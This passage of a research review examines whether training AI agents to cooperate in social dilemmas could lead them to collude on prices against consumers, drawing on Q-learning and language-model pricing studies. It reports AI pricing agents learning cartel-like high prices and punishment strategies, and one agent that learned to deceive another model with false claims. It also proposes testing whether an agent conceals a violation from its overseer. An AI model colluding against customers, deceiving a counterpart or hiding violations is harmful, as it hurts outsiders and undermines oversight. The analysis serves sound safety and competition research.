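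The hypothesis depends heavily on the words "broadly distributed". In the market example, the high price costs consumers 7 and earns the two shops 4. If the consumers could organise as well as the shops, they could offer the shops 5 to start competing again. Both sides would accept, because the shops would have 9 instead of 8 and the consumers 5 instead of 3. The cartel would then end, much as the hypothesis predicts. But the consumers would be paying 5 for competition they used to get free, and the shops would have learned that threatening a cartel is profitable. In practice, two shops can also organise far more easily than thousands of customers.

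Dafoe and colleagues ask whether some skills favour cooperation over coercion, and suggest contracts that all parties sign, trusted mediators and norms against lying. These measures may well make threats and deception less common, but they do much less against collusion, because cartel members also benefit from honest messages and binding contracts among themselves.

Later researchers have repeated the warning more often than they have tested it. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues listed collusion as one of three types of failure. Two experimental papers from 2026, both described below, raise it in their closing statements on ethics and impact.

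### Rewards that include other agents

When a developer moves a training method from the bay to the market, a simple learning program that sees only moves and earnings learns the same behaviour in both, because both settings give it the same data, as the tables in the first section show. Language models also read the story that describes each setting, so whether they would learn the same behaviour in both is an open question.

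In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and repeats those that earn more reward. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used this method to train several open language models on three two-player dilemmas, rewarding each agent only for its own payoff. All the models became greedy, including those that had started out fairly cooperative.

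The most direct remedy is to reward each agent for the sum of all the agents' payoffs. In the table from the first section, the sum is 8 if both hold back, 6 if one does and 4 if neither does. Holding back therefore adds 2 to an agent's reward whatever the other agent does, so the dilemma disappears. Piche and colleagues tried this in a game about dividing coins, where the two players value the coins differently and can tell each other so. Agents trained on the sum earned 49.9 each per round, almost the maximum, compared with 27.5 for pairs of greedy agents. But they earned only 17.5 against greedy agents, which earned 50.6.

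Two shops trained to maximize their combined profits would keep prices high even if they met only once, without promises, threats or any model of the other shop. The premise about abilities is therefore too strong, because changing agents' goals can also produce cooperation, and the new goal is as harmful in the market as the abilities would be. An economist looking for punishment for price cuts would find none. Consumers would have one protection, because a third shop could undercut these two without retaliation.

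### Aversion to unequal outcomes

Another method penalizes inequality between agents. In a simple two-agent version, an agent loses *b* for each unit it earns more than the other and *c* for each unit it earns less. If B holds back, A can earn 4 by doing the same, or 6 by going all out. Going all out puts A 6 ahead, so its reward is 6 − 6*b*, which is no better than holding back when *b* ≥ 1/3. If B goes all out, A still does better by going all out too, so both going all out remains an equilibrium.

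*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) tested both kinds of inequity aversion in longer games, where the benefits of restraint come later. Agents that disliked being ahead did best at providing public goods. In groups of five, two of these agents reliably cleaned up waste for everyone, but this worked only if enough of the group shared the aversion. Agents that disliked being behind were better at protecting a shared resource. A few were enough because they punished greedy agents immediately.

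In the market, each shop compares itself with the other shop. A shop that dislikes being ahead will not undercut its rival, and one that dislikes being behind will punish a rival that undercuts it. Adding consumers to the comparison could make collusion more likely. When the shops compete, each earns 2 while consumers gain 10, so each shop is 8 behind. When both keep prices high, each earns 4 and consumers gain 3, so each shop is 1 ahead. A shop that dislikes being behind would have an extra reason to raise its price. The effect depends largely on whether the designer treats consumers as one party or as thousands of people who each gain very little, and the method provides no way to decide which is right.

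### Shaping how the other agent learns

Ordinary learning agents treat their partners as a fixed part of the environment. In opponent shaping, an agent instead chooses its behaviour partly for its effect on what the other agent will learn. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known version, LOLA.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the lists of numbers that determine how agents 1 and 2 behave, and let *V*₁ and *V*₂ be the totals they can expect to earn, with later rounds counting for less. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ in the direction that raises *V*₁ fastest, written ∇₁*V*₁, by a step of size δ. A LOLA agent first assumes that agent 2 is about to take an ordinary learning step of its own, η∇₂*V*₂. It then asks what it would earn after that step, and adjusts θ₁ to raise this amount. To a first approximation the update is

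θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁*V*₁ + δη(∇₂*V*₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂*V*₂.

The last term is new. Its first factor, ∇₂*V*₁, measures how changes in agent 2's behaviour affect agent 1's earnings. The second, ∇₁∇₂*V*₂, measures how changes in agent 1's behaviour alter the direction in which agent 2 learns. Their product moves agent 1 towards behaviour that leads agent 2 to learn something useful to agent 1. For example, if agent 1 responds to greed by being greedy itself, agent 2 earns more by holding back and so learns to do that.

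In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other. Pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other's last move. Foerster and colleagues stress that the agents cooperate out of self-interest, and that either one gains by switching from ordinary learning to LOLA. A firm would therefore have a commercial reason to use such a method for pricing, even if it had no wish to form a cartel. There seems to be no published study of LOLA agents setting prices.

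LOLA requires too much computation for language models because the amount grows with the square of the number of parameters. Piche and colleagues adapted a related method that needs less, called Advantage Alignment. An action's "advantage" is how much better it turned out than expected. Ordinary training reinforces actions in proportion to the agent's own advantage, *A*₁. Advantage Alignment uses roughly *A*₁ + *k*·*S*₁·*A*₂, where *A*₂ is the action's advantage for the partner, *S*₁ is a running total of the agent's own past advantages, and *k* is a constant. The agent therefore learns to help its partner when it has been doing well, and to hurt its partner when it has been doing badly and *S*₁ is negative.

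In a game about dividing several kinds of goods, agents trained this way earned 109.8 with each other, 86% of the possible maximum, while pairs of greedy agents earned 82.5. Against an always-greedy partner they lost narrowly, 82.0 to 86.5. They also took advantage of unconditional cooperators, earning 134 to the partner's 102.7. Two of the eight training runs failed and produced greedy agents. In the coin game, a selfish learner practised against a trained agent that was no longer learning. The learner found no way to exploit the agent and learned to cooperate. A similar learner facing GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, learned to cheat it, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock.

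An agent that can teach greedy fleets to hold back would be welcome in the bay, but in the market it would teach a competitor to stop undercutting. Tran and Yu (2026) provide evidence for this effect on pricing in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*. They trained small language models to set prices against a rival programmed to play tit-for-tat, and models that took future profit into account learned to charge the monopoly price. Models trained against copies of themselves ended up near the competitive price. So if cooperation training also led a shop's agent to reciprocate when setting prices, that one shop could be enough to raise prices in a market of otherwise selfish learners.

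Advantage Alignment is hard to use in real markets because training requires data on how each action affected the other agent's reward, and competing shops do not normally share their profit figures. A software supplier that serves both shops, or trains its agents in a simulated market, would not have this problem.

### Cooperation between similar agents

Agents may also cooperate because they expect to think alike. Suppose A believes that if it changes its move, B will make the same change with probability *s*. If both are holding back, A expects to earn 2*s* + 6(1 − *s*) = 6 − 4*s* by going all out. Holding back earns 4, so A holds back when *s* ≥ 0.5. The threshold is the same as in the repeated game, but here it applies even if the agents play only once. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since A's choice doesn't cause B's.

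In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models reason this way. They told nine models how similar they were to their co-player, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and asked them to play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Six models never cooperated at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and never above that, while GPT-4o chose more or less at random. The experiments covered five games, and cooperation became much harder with more than two players.

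The models responded to the similarity score largely regardless of its source. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores described as based on random coin tosses. When Kundu and colleagues computed real scores from tests of moral reasoning and personality, pairs of models recovered about 72% of the gain from full cooperation. With scores from a very hard test of expert knowledge, they recovered almost none of it, because their answers to the test differed so much. When models judged their similarity themselves, they recovered 40% to 80%.

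The study supplied these scores in a prompt rather than through training, but a developer could train a model to respond to them more reliably. Fleets that ran on the same model could then protect the bay without a treaty, but two shops on the same model could also keep prices high without repeated meetings, messages or threats. Each shop could learn from public information which model the other used. The study measured only the players' payoffs, so it provides no evidence about effects on outsiders. According to its ethical statement, similar agents may collude against users or third parties.

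### Changing the game instead of the agent

All the methods so far change what an agent wants, how it learns or how it thinks about its partner. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the agents the same and changed the rules under which they interacted. They told six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. They then added several mechanisms, one at a time, and recorded more than 50,000 decisions in total. A score of 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates. The last column shows results from a simulated population in which users abandon models that earn little.

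| Mechanism | What the agents can do | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Meet once | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | Meet the same partner again | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, short | See a new partner's record | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Reputation, long | Also see the records of past partners | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Mediation | Let a third party move for them | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | Agree on payments that depend on moves | 0.80 | 1.00 |

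The models cooperated less when they had more information about their partners. Their most frequent stated reasons for their choices were self-interest and strategic equilibrium. They cooperated when a mechanism made it in their interest.

Tewolde and colleagues also prove a theorem that explains why these mechanisms can work. If every player prefers another outcome to a Nash equilibrium, contracts and mediation can support that outcome in equilibrium. Repetition and the long form of reputation can too, if the game is likely enough to continue. Only the preferences of players in the game count, so the theorem covers the shops' cartel as well as the fishery, because both shops prefer 4 to 2. A contract requiring a shop that undercuts the other to compensate it would sustain the cartel. A court would probably refuse to enforce that contract, but an automated payment system might enforce it.

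CoopEval, like the similarity study, reports only the players' payoffs, and its impact statement warns about collusion. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, says he and his colleagues are studying whether mechanisms can support useful cooperation without making collusion against third parties easier. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) extends the comparison to a marketplace with several goods, and adds sanctions, a judicial mechanism and agents that attack the system.

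### Selfish learners can raise prices too

One reply to the dual-use argument is that high prices don't require cooperation training. Simple reinforcement learners rewarded only for their own profit have reached them in many simulations. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026) compares agents that always faced the same rival with agents that regularly changed rivals. Keeping the same rival was enough to raise profits in all twenty pairs of runs, by 27% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly levels. Prices rose about as much when agents could not see their rival's prices and so could not have been punishing price cuts.

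In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026), even simpler software reaches high prices by estimating demand with a faulty model and then picking the price that looks most profitable. The near-monopoly prices in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* also arose without cooperation training.

A ban on cooperation training would therefore not keep prices competitive, but the training could still lead models to collude when they would otherwise compete. The language models that Tran and Yu trained against their own copies priced close to the competitive level, and those that Piche and colleagues trained selfishly were greedy in every dilemma.

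Some theory supports the idea that abilities useful in dilemmas also help cartels. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) studies firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce and can remember a limited number of past rounds. A longer memory never lowers collusion, measured by what the firms expect to earn. Their actual earnings can vary, so even here the link between ability and harm is looser than the argument suggests.

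### Counting outsiders in the reward

Developers could also include outsiders in the reward. Suppose each agent's reward is the sum of both agents' earnings plus *v* times the outsiders' gain. In the market, keeping prices high is worth 8 + 3*v* and competing is worth 4 + 10*v*, so competing is worth more once *v* exceeds 4/7. In the bay, holding back is worth 8 + 5*v* and going all out is worth 4 + *v*, so holding back is worth more for any non-negative *v*. With *v* = 1, the agents would behave well in both places. They would still protect the fish if developers also counted the wholesaler, who loses 3 when catches are small, because the town gains 4.

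The calculation is easy because the tables list everyone affected and what they gain. A real designer has to find the outsiders and measure their losses, and the agents may learn to manipulate the measurements. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability* describes a study by Gallego in which agents became more cooperative when they were given several measures of social welfare, but also found ways to exploit the definitions of those measures without making anyone better off. A designer who relies on the sum of gains and losses could also approve a cartel, if the sellers gain more than the buyers lose.

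A shop owner also has little commercial reason to buy an agent whose reward gives customers' savings more than half the weight of the shop's profits. Organisations that run all the agents in a system can choose such a reward, but in a market of competing firms, a regulator or a platform would probably have to require it.

### Ability and inclination

The Cooperative AI Foundation distinguishes between capabilities, which are what an agent can do, and propensities, which are what it tends to do, and gives deception as an example. Similarly, an agent could understand how to run a cartel and still compete. If training can separate the capability to collude from the propensity to do so, the dual-use argument is much weaker, because the skills would be dangerous only in agents inclined to misuse them.

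CoopEval suggests that the ability is already widespread. The models had no special training for its mechanisms, but most of the contracts they proposed made cooperation the best choice. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposals made cooperating at least as good as free-riding, whatever the other players did. Keeping cooperative skills out of capable models therefore looks close to hopeless, and cooperation training may mostly add the inclination to use them.

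That would be good news if developers trained the right inclination. The models in CoopEval cooperated mainly because it benefited them, and an agent with that motive would keep prices high for the same reason. Training on the players' summed rewards gives an agent a more generous motive, but only towards the other players. To behave well in both the bay and the market, an agent has to care how outsiders fare, or at least recognise when people are entitled to have it act independently. None of the four training methods rewards either.

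Developers also cannot safely assume that future agents will have the same tendencies as current models. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out that current models' tendencies come mainly from fine-tuning them to be helpful and harmless. Agents trained for other purposes may have quite different tendencies.

### Whether training carries over

The premise about new settings has the least evidence. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) offers some support, because agents that learned to collude through improved prompts also colluded in markets not used in the optimisation. But those were still markets, so the result is little evidence of whether behaviour learned in fishing would carry over to pricing.

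Other results suggest that learned collusion can be quite narrow. Tran and Yu taught models with at most 4 billion parameters to start a price war whenever a rival cheated, by forcing such wars into one in ten of their responses during training. The models learned to do this, but in three of four runs they did it only in situations like those where the researchers had forced it. Multiplying all prices by ten, with the game otherwise unchanged, also broke some of the high-price arrangements. Larger models may well generalise better.

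A pilot experiment in *Sticky Collusion* (2026) tested agents with new partners rather than in new settings. Two agents built on GPT-6-Luna set prices in each of five markets, and three pairs settled into collusion. When these pairs were left intact, their prices stayed in the collusive range for all 30 further periods recorded. After a fresh agent replaced one member of each pair, prices were in that range for only 9 of 30 periods. Customers gained nothing from the breakdown, because the new agents opened with prices above the monopoly level. The collusion seems to have depended on what each pair remembered. But the replacements had the same training as the agents they replaced, so the pilot cannot show how far habits from training would spread.

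### The missing experiment

The obvious test is to train agents on dilemmas and then put them in a market, but nobody seems to have published such an experiment. Tran and Yu come closest, but they trained their agents in the market itself. None of the training studies described here tested its agents against an overseer either.

Such an experiment could train copies of one language model on the same set of dilemmas in different ways. One group would learn from each agent's own reward, another from the agents' summed rewards, and a third through Advantage Alignment. A fourth group would play some games in which restraint hurts an outsider, and its reward would count the outsider's losses. No group would train on markets or monitoring tasks.

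The researchers would then test every group in both the bay and the market, with identical payoffs for the agents but different consequences for outsiders. Next, they would use a more realistic pricing task, since models may recognise the toy version, and a task in which one agent reviews another's work and can report or conceal a violation. In every task, they would record what happened to the outsiders or the principal. They would run each test twice, once with an ordinary business goal and once with an explicit instruction to collude, to help separate the agents' inclination to collude from their ability to do so.

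The selfishly trained group is the right comparison because any further training may change how a model sets prices. The experiment would also need many training runs. In Tran and Yu's main test, pairs of agents enforced high prices in four of nine runs, which is compatible with a true rate from 14% to 79%.

If the groups trained to cooperate held back more than the selfish group in the bay and also charged more in the market, that would be the evidence the dual-use argument now lacks. If they charged more only when told to collude, the training would have taught them how to collude without making them inclined to do it. If only the group trained with outsiders behaved well in both places, developers would have good reason to include outsiders in cooperation training from the start.

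## Pricing algorithms and the economists' test for collusion

In the market example, each shop earns 4 when both keep prices high, and a shop that undercuts the other can earn 6 for a while. So when both shops keep charging a high price, an economist wants to know why neither undercuts. Perhaps each expects a price cut to start a price war that would cost more than the cut earns, or perhaps neither has noticed that a cut would be profitable.

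Most economists call a high price collusion only if the prospect of a price war holds it up, though buyers pay the same either way. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) write in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that collusion is "not simply a synonym of high prices". It requires a strategy that rewards restraint and punishes undercutting. The reason for this requirement is partly practical, because a firm whose software overlooks easy profits will probably replace it, and then the price falls. If each firm is already doing the best it can given the other's threat, neither has a reason to change and the high price can last. Foxabbott and colleagues' strong definition of collusion is similar in that it requires a Nash equilibrium.

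This view suggests an experiment: force one seller to cut its price, and watch what the other does.

### How simple programs learned to charge more

Calvano and colleagues tested whether software could learn to punish undercutting without being told to. They used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning in which the program keeps a table of estimates. Each row is a situation, here the two prices that the sellers charged in the last period, and each column is a price the program could charge now. With 15 possible prices, there are 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 3,375 cells. The value in each cell, *Q*, estimates the total profit that follows from charging that price in that situation, with later profits counting for less.

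After each period, the program updates the one cell it has just used:

*Q* ← (1 − *α*)*Q* + *α*(*π* + *δM*).

Here *π* is the profit it has just earned, *M* is the highest value in the row for the new situation, and *δ* is the weight on the next period, written *w* in the first section. The learning rate *α* sets how quickly new experience replaces old. In the main experiment, *α* was 0.15 and *δ* was 0.95.

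Suppose the cell for undercutting a high price holds 6.0. The program undercuts and earns 0.36, a good profit for one period. But its rival responds with a low price, and the best cell in the new row is worth only 5.8. The updated value is 0.85 × 6.0 + 0.15 × (0.36 + 0.95 × 5.8), or about 5.98. The program's estimate of the value of undercutting has fallen slightly, although the program has no concept of a rival or a threat.

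A program that always chose the price that looked best so far would never learn about the other prices. Calvano and colleagues therefore had their programs choose prices at random at first, then do so less and less often. In the main experiment, about 2% of choices were still random after a million periods.

The two programs sold similar but not identical products, so the cheaper seller attracted more customers but not all of them. Each unit cost 1 to supply. The competitive price, at which neither seller could gain by changing its own price in a single period, was about 1.47. The monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' combined profit, was about 1.92. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, and nearly all ended with both programs' choices unchanged for 100,000 periods.

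To compare results across markets, they used a profit index:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The score is 0 if sellers earn what they would under competition and 1 if they earn as much as a monopoly would. Two shops in the market example that averaged 3.7 each would score (3.7 − 2)/(4 − 2) = 0.85, which was also the average in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment. In their market, each seller earns about 0.223 per period at the competitive price and 0.337 at the monopoly price, so a score of 0.85 means a profit of about 0.320.

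The result held under many changes. The index stayed between 0.7 and 0.9 across a wide range of learning settings. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. When one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's, it was still 0.71. It dropped most, to below 0.6, when a competitor entered and left at random.

The programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods, sometimes millions, to settle. If a period lasted a few minutes, that would take several years, although profits started to rise much earlier. Firms could train their software in a simulation first, but it would then have to compete with rivals it had not encountered in training.

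### The forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues then took programs that had finished learning and forced one to cut its price for a single period. The other program followed its learned strategy throughout, and the first returned to its own learned strategy in the next period.

In one common case, both sellers settle on a price of 1.78. Under the paper's demand formula, a seller that cuts to about 1.62 raises its profit for that period from 0.323 to 0.355. In the next period, the other seller drops its price to about 1.54. If both charge 1.54, the seller that made the cut earns only 0.25, so the first period of the price war costs it more than twice what the cut gained. Prices then climb back to their old level, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the cut loses money overall.

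The programs never used the grim trigger from the first section, which punishes a breach forever. Calvano and colleagues explain that programs that experiment will sooner or later cut their prices by accident. A grim trigger would then leave them stuck in a price war, so only strategies that forgive can survive training.

They offer two further reasons to regard the price wars as punishment. First, after a small forced cut, both prices fell below the level of the cut, which would not be expected if they were merely drifting back to where they had settled. Second, the programs priced close to the competitive level when punishment was impossible or useless. Programs without a memory could not react to a cut, and their profits were only slightly above the competitive level. When *δ* was 0.35, so that future profits had little weight, the index fell to 0.16, and rounding to the 15 available prices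 could account for most of that.

### High prices from incomplete learning

A price war followed by a recovery does not prove that cheating fails to pay, even though it looks like deterrence. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs in the same market, switched off the learning and repeated the test. They saw the same pattern, with the other seller's price falling in 1,013 pairs and 98% of pairs returning to their earlier prices or cycle of prices.

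They then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, which another cartel member ought to welcome. In 960 pairs, the other seller instead cut its price, to about 1.51 on average. An observer therefore can't infer from a price war that anyone was punishing a price cut. The result doesn't refute the punishment account by itself, because a strategy may punish any departure from the usual price, including an increase.

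The recovery of prices after a cut is also ambiguous. In 92% of Calvano and colleagues' sessions, the programs returned to their long-run prices from every possible pair of starting prices. They saw this as an ability to restart cooperation after any disturbance. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found much the same in 914 of their 1,024 pairs, but they conclude that if every starting point leads back to the same prices, the return after a price cut is no evidence of a response to cheating.

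The best evidence from Lopes de Moraes and De Losso concerns the profit from cheating. In the original test, a seller cuts its price for one period and then returns to its learned strategy, so it joins the price war that its own cut started. A cleverer cheater would choose every later price by anticipating its rival's reactions. With the rival's strategy fixed, they could calculate the best plan exactly. It raised the cheater's profit by 17.5% on average, although the one-period cut lost money in 92% of pairs. In all but one pair, at least one seller could have gained by cheating. The price war therefore deterred the simple price cut in the test but would not have deterred a seller that planned ahead.

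This is hard to reconcile with Calvano and colleagues' finding that about half of their sessions reached an equilibrium and that programs lost only 0.2% on average by not playing the best response. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso don't dispute those numbers, but they measure the gain from deviating differently. They also trained their main pairs for a fixed two million periods, restarting the market every 10,000. They repeated the whole analysis under the original training rules on five pairs, too few to show how common profitable cheating is under those rules.

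A Q-learning program can fail to discover that cheating is profitable because it updates its estimate only for the price it charged, and it has almost stopped experimenting by the time its rival's behaviour has settled. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes tested short-sighted programs that also updated their estimates for other prices, by calculating what each would have earned. These programs' prices fell to the competitive level, which suggests that ordinary learners charged high prices because of gaps in what they had learned.

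Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that some programs in that debate explore at random and others mechanically, and that those which explore at random learn genuine collusion. Theory allows for both genuine collusion and high prices without it. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives conditions under which Q-learning sellers charge the high price whatever has happened before, with no punishment or reward, and other conditions under which they follow a grim trigger, which punishes any price cut permanently.

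What the programs learn is specific to the partner they trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired each trained program with one it had not trained with, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, then recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso kept learning switched off after swapping partners, and an index based on prices fell from 0.67 to 0.13. The language models in *Sticky Collusion* lost their arrangements in a similar way when one partner changed. A firm that buys a ready-trained program is therefore unlikely to start colluding with its rivals immediately, unless those rivals have bought programs trained alongside it.

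Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, study firms that each choose a pre-trained pricing program and a rule for adapting it, then face a rival for a limited time. When the firms had equal costs, all three kinds of software tested, including language models, had at least one equilibrium with collusive profits. But the researchers found no evidence of credible threats, meaning threats a firm would gain by carrying out. Among Q-learning programs, unequal costs greatly reduced collusion when firms chose their software sensibly. Calvano and colleagues had found that unequal costs reduced collusion much less, but their firms could not choose their software.

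These results leave little doubt that Q-learning programs can reach high prices in this kind of market, but it is much less clear that threats keep the prices there. The difference matters to a regulator because a high price that depends on poor learning may disappear when one firm buys better software.

### High prices without threats

Better pricing software may not always lower prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, one seller uses a learning method with a strong performance guarantee, and the other finds a profitable way to price against it. Quanta Magazine reported the result in October 2025 in *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*.

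The strongest version of that guarantee is called "no swap regret". It means that, over many rounds, a seller could not have earned noticeably more by replacing every use of one price with some other price. In 2024, Jason Hartline, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, and two students showed that in a model of a market, prices become competitive if both sellers use methods with this guarantee. Problems arise when only one seller uses such a method.

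For example, in a simplified market, sellers A and B have no costs, and each round a single buyer takes the cheaper offer and pays at most 1. Ordinary competition would drive the price close to 0. Seller A uses a learning method with the guarantee. Seller B ignores A and draws its price at random from a fixed distribution. B charges 1 in 37% of rounds and between 0.37 and 1 in the rest, and the chance that it charges at least *p* in that range is 0.37/*p*.

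If A charges 0.50, it is the cheaper seller in 74% of rounds and earns 0.37 on average. If A charges just under 1, it sells in only 37% of rounds but still earns about 0.37 on average. Every price in this range is equally profitable for A, so B can make the highest one best by changing its probabilities slightly. A then learns to charge nearly 1. B makes the sale whenever it draws a lower price, and it also earns about 0.37 a round. The buyer pays 0.74 on average.

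A could not earn more with any other algorithm, because no price earns more than about 0.37 against B. B could earn more for a while by always charging slightly less than A, but A would learn to lower its price in response. Numerical results in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* suggest that prices in this kind of situation reach at least 0.74 of the monopoly price. The proofs guarantee only a smaller share, so "near-monopoly" slightly overstates the result. But the proofs cover a wide range of behaviour, since they require only that B earn at least as much as it would by pricing at random.

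If an investigator makes A charge 0.50 for one round, B's next price still comes from the same random draw as before. The investigator sees no price war, and so no sign of punishment, even though the buyer is paying far more than under competition. The test for threats therefore fails in both directions. It can detect a price war where cheating would be profitable, and it can miss high prices where both sellers are already doing as well as they can.

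The researchers Quanta interviewed disagree about how to respond. Hartline would ban all pricing algorithms except those with no swap regret, and he and his students have a method for checking this property without reading the code. He says sellers A and B are not colluding, because he considers collusion "a two-way thing" that a single player must be able to avoid. Aaron Roth, who co-wrote the paper, has no remedy. Seller B's only fault is ignoring its rival's prices, and Roth notes that being "kind of dumb" has not historically been illegal.

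### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu. Hammond and colleagues' example in the first section comes from this study. Pricing software became widely available to these stations in 2017. The researchers compared margins (retail price minus wholesale cost) before and after stations adopted the software.

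The usually quoted figures come from the 2020 working paper. Margins rose by 9% on average at stations with a local competitor and did not rise at stations without one. In places with exactly two stations, margins rose by 28% when both adopted the software and did not change when only one did. Two later papers on language models, Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) and *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* by Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), cite the version published in 2024 for the same pattern, that margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted. Neither repeats the percentages, so 9% and 28% are best cited as working-paper estimates.

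Margins rose only where all the competing stations had the software, which suggests that the increase came from interaction between the programs. If the software had only predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. The working paper also found that margins started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which would fit a slow learning process.

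But the researchers did not know which stations used the software. They inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to competitors, so they probably misclassified some stations. Stations that expect higher margins may also be more likely to adopt the software. To deal with this, the researchers used adoption decisions at a brand's headquarters to predict adoption at each of its stations. This isolates the software's effect only if headquarters made no other changes affecting margins at the same time.

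The study makes a fairly strong case that adoption by all local competitors raised margins, but it can't show how. The researchers had price data but not the programs' code, and they couldn't make a station cut its price to see how its neighbour responded. The increase is consistent with learned punishment, with the incomplete learning seen in the Q-learning experiments, or with two programs reacting so quickly that undercutting gains nothing.

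### Language models as sellers

Language models can start charging high prices within 300 periods, rather than hundreds of thousands. In 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices for both sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market. They instructed each agent to maximise its long-run profit and did not mention coordination. In each period, the agents saw recent results and their own notes on plans and insights. Lee recounts that they quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Apparently harmless changes in wording affected how high prices went, and the agents often expressed concern about price wars in their notes.

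All the sellers in that experiment ran on the same model. Keppo and colleagues tested what happens when sellers differ. They built their main agents on an open 32-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek and ran each combination ten times for up to 1,000 periods. Two patient agents, prompted to value future profits highly, settled on an average price of 1.80, which is 22% above the competitive price and gives a profit index of about 0.91 by the demand formula. Two agents that focused only on immediate profit priced competitively.

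Most differences between the sellers lowered prices. The price was only 10% above the competitive level when one agent was patient and the other impatient, and 7% above when only one agent could see its rival's past prices. A language model facing a Q-learning program never settled on a stable high price. A difference in model size had almost no effect. When one of the two patient agents had only 14 billion parameters, prices still ended 21% above the competitive level.

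Adding sellers made prices less stable in Keppo and colleagues' experiments, but did not bring them close to the competitive level. The paper also reports that collusion breaks down as sellers are added, with three agents charging 36% above the competitive price, four charging 11% above it and five only 3%. These percentages understate the gap because they all use the competitive price for two sellers, 1.47, and the competitive price falls as more sellers join. Lee calculates it as 1.33 for four sellers under the same demand formula, so four agents charging 1.63 were 23% above it. For five sellers the formula gives about 1.31, so their final price of 1.51 was about 15% too high. The four agents' profit index was about 0.57, almost the same as that of Calvano and colleagues' four Q-learning programs.

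A high price can also overstate collusion. In a robustness check, Keppo and colleagues replaced the open model with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and two patient agents charged 2.31, which is 57% above the competitive price and well above the monopoly price of 1.92. At that price, so many customers would stop buying that each seller would earn only about 0.24, an index of 0.14. The agents made their customers worse off than a well-run cartel would have, but gained little. When the prompt told the same agents to avoid collusion, their prices fell almost to cost, which is below the competitive level.

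### Markets that mix several models

Lee's experiment covers more mixtures of models. Four sellers competed for 200 periods, each running on the cheapest current model from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek, with reasoning at its lowest setting. Lee tested markets with all four sellers using the same model, markets with two sellers on each of two models, for every possible pair, and a market with one seller on each model. Each combination was run 20 times. The agents could not communicate. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The table shows results for the last 50 periods.

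| Sellers | Average price | Profit index | Runs with stable prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 of 20 |
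| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 of 20 |

The GPT sellers have the lowest profit index and the highest price. Their prices drifted up past the monopoly level and never settled, so an analyst who looked only at profits would mistake this for fierce competition. The Gemini sellers made a different mistake in 4 of their 20 runs. All four sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00, earned less than half of the competitive profit, and described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

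Mixing models did not reliably protect buyers. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Adding Gemini tended to raise the index, because every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and prices stopped falling after about 30 periods. Mixing Claude with DeepSeek or GPT tended to lower the index, because Claude opened at 2.50 and then followed its rivals down. Only the market with one of each model was clearly less collusive than the single-model markets. The effects in the other mixtures could be due to chance once Lee allows for the number of comparisons. A 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, which Lee cites, also found that pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

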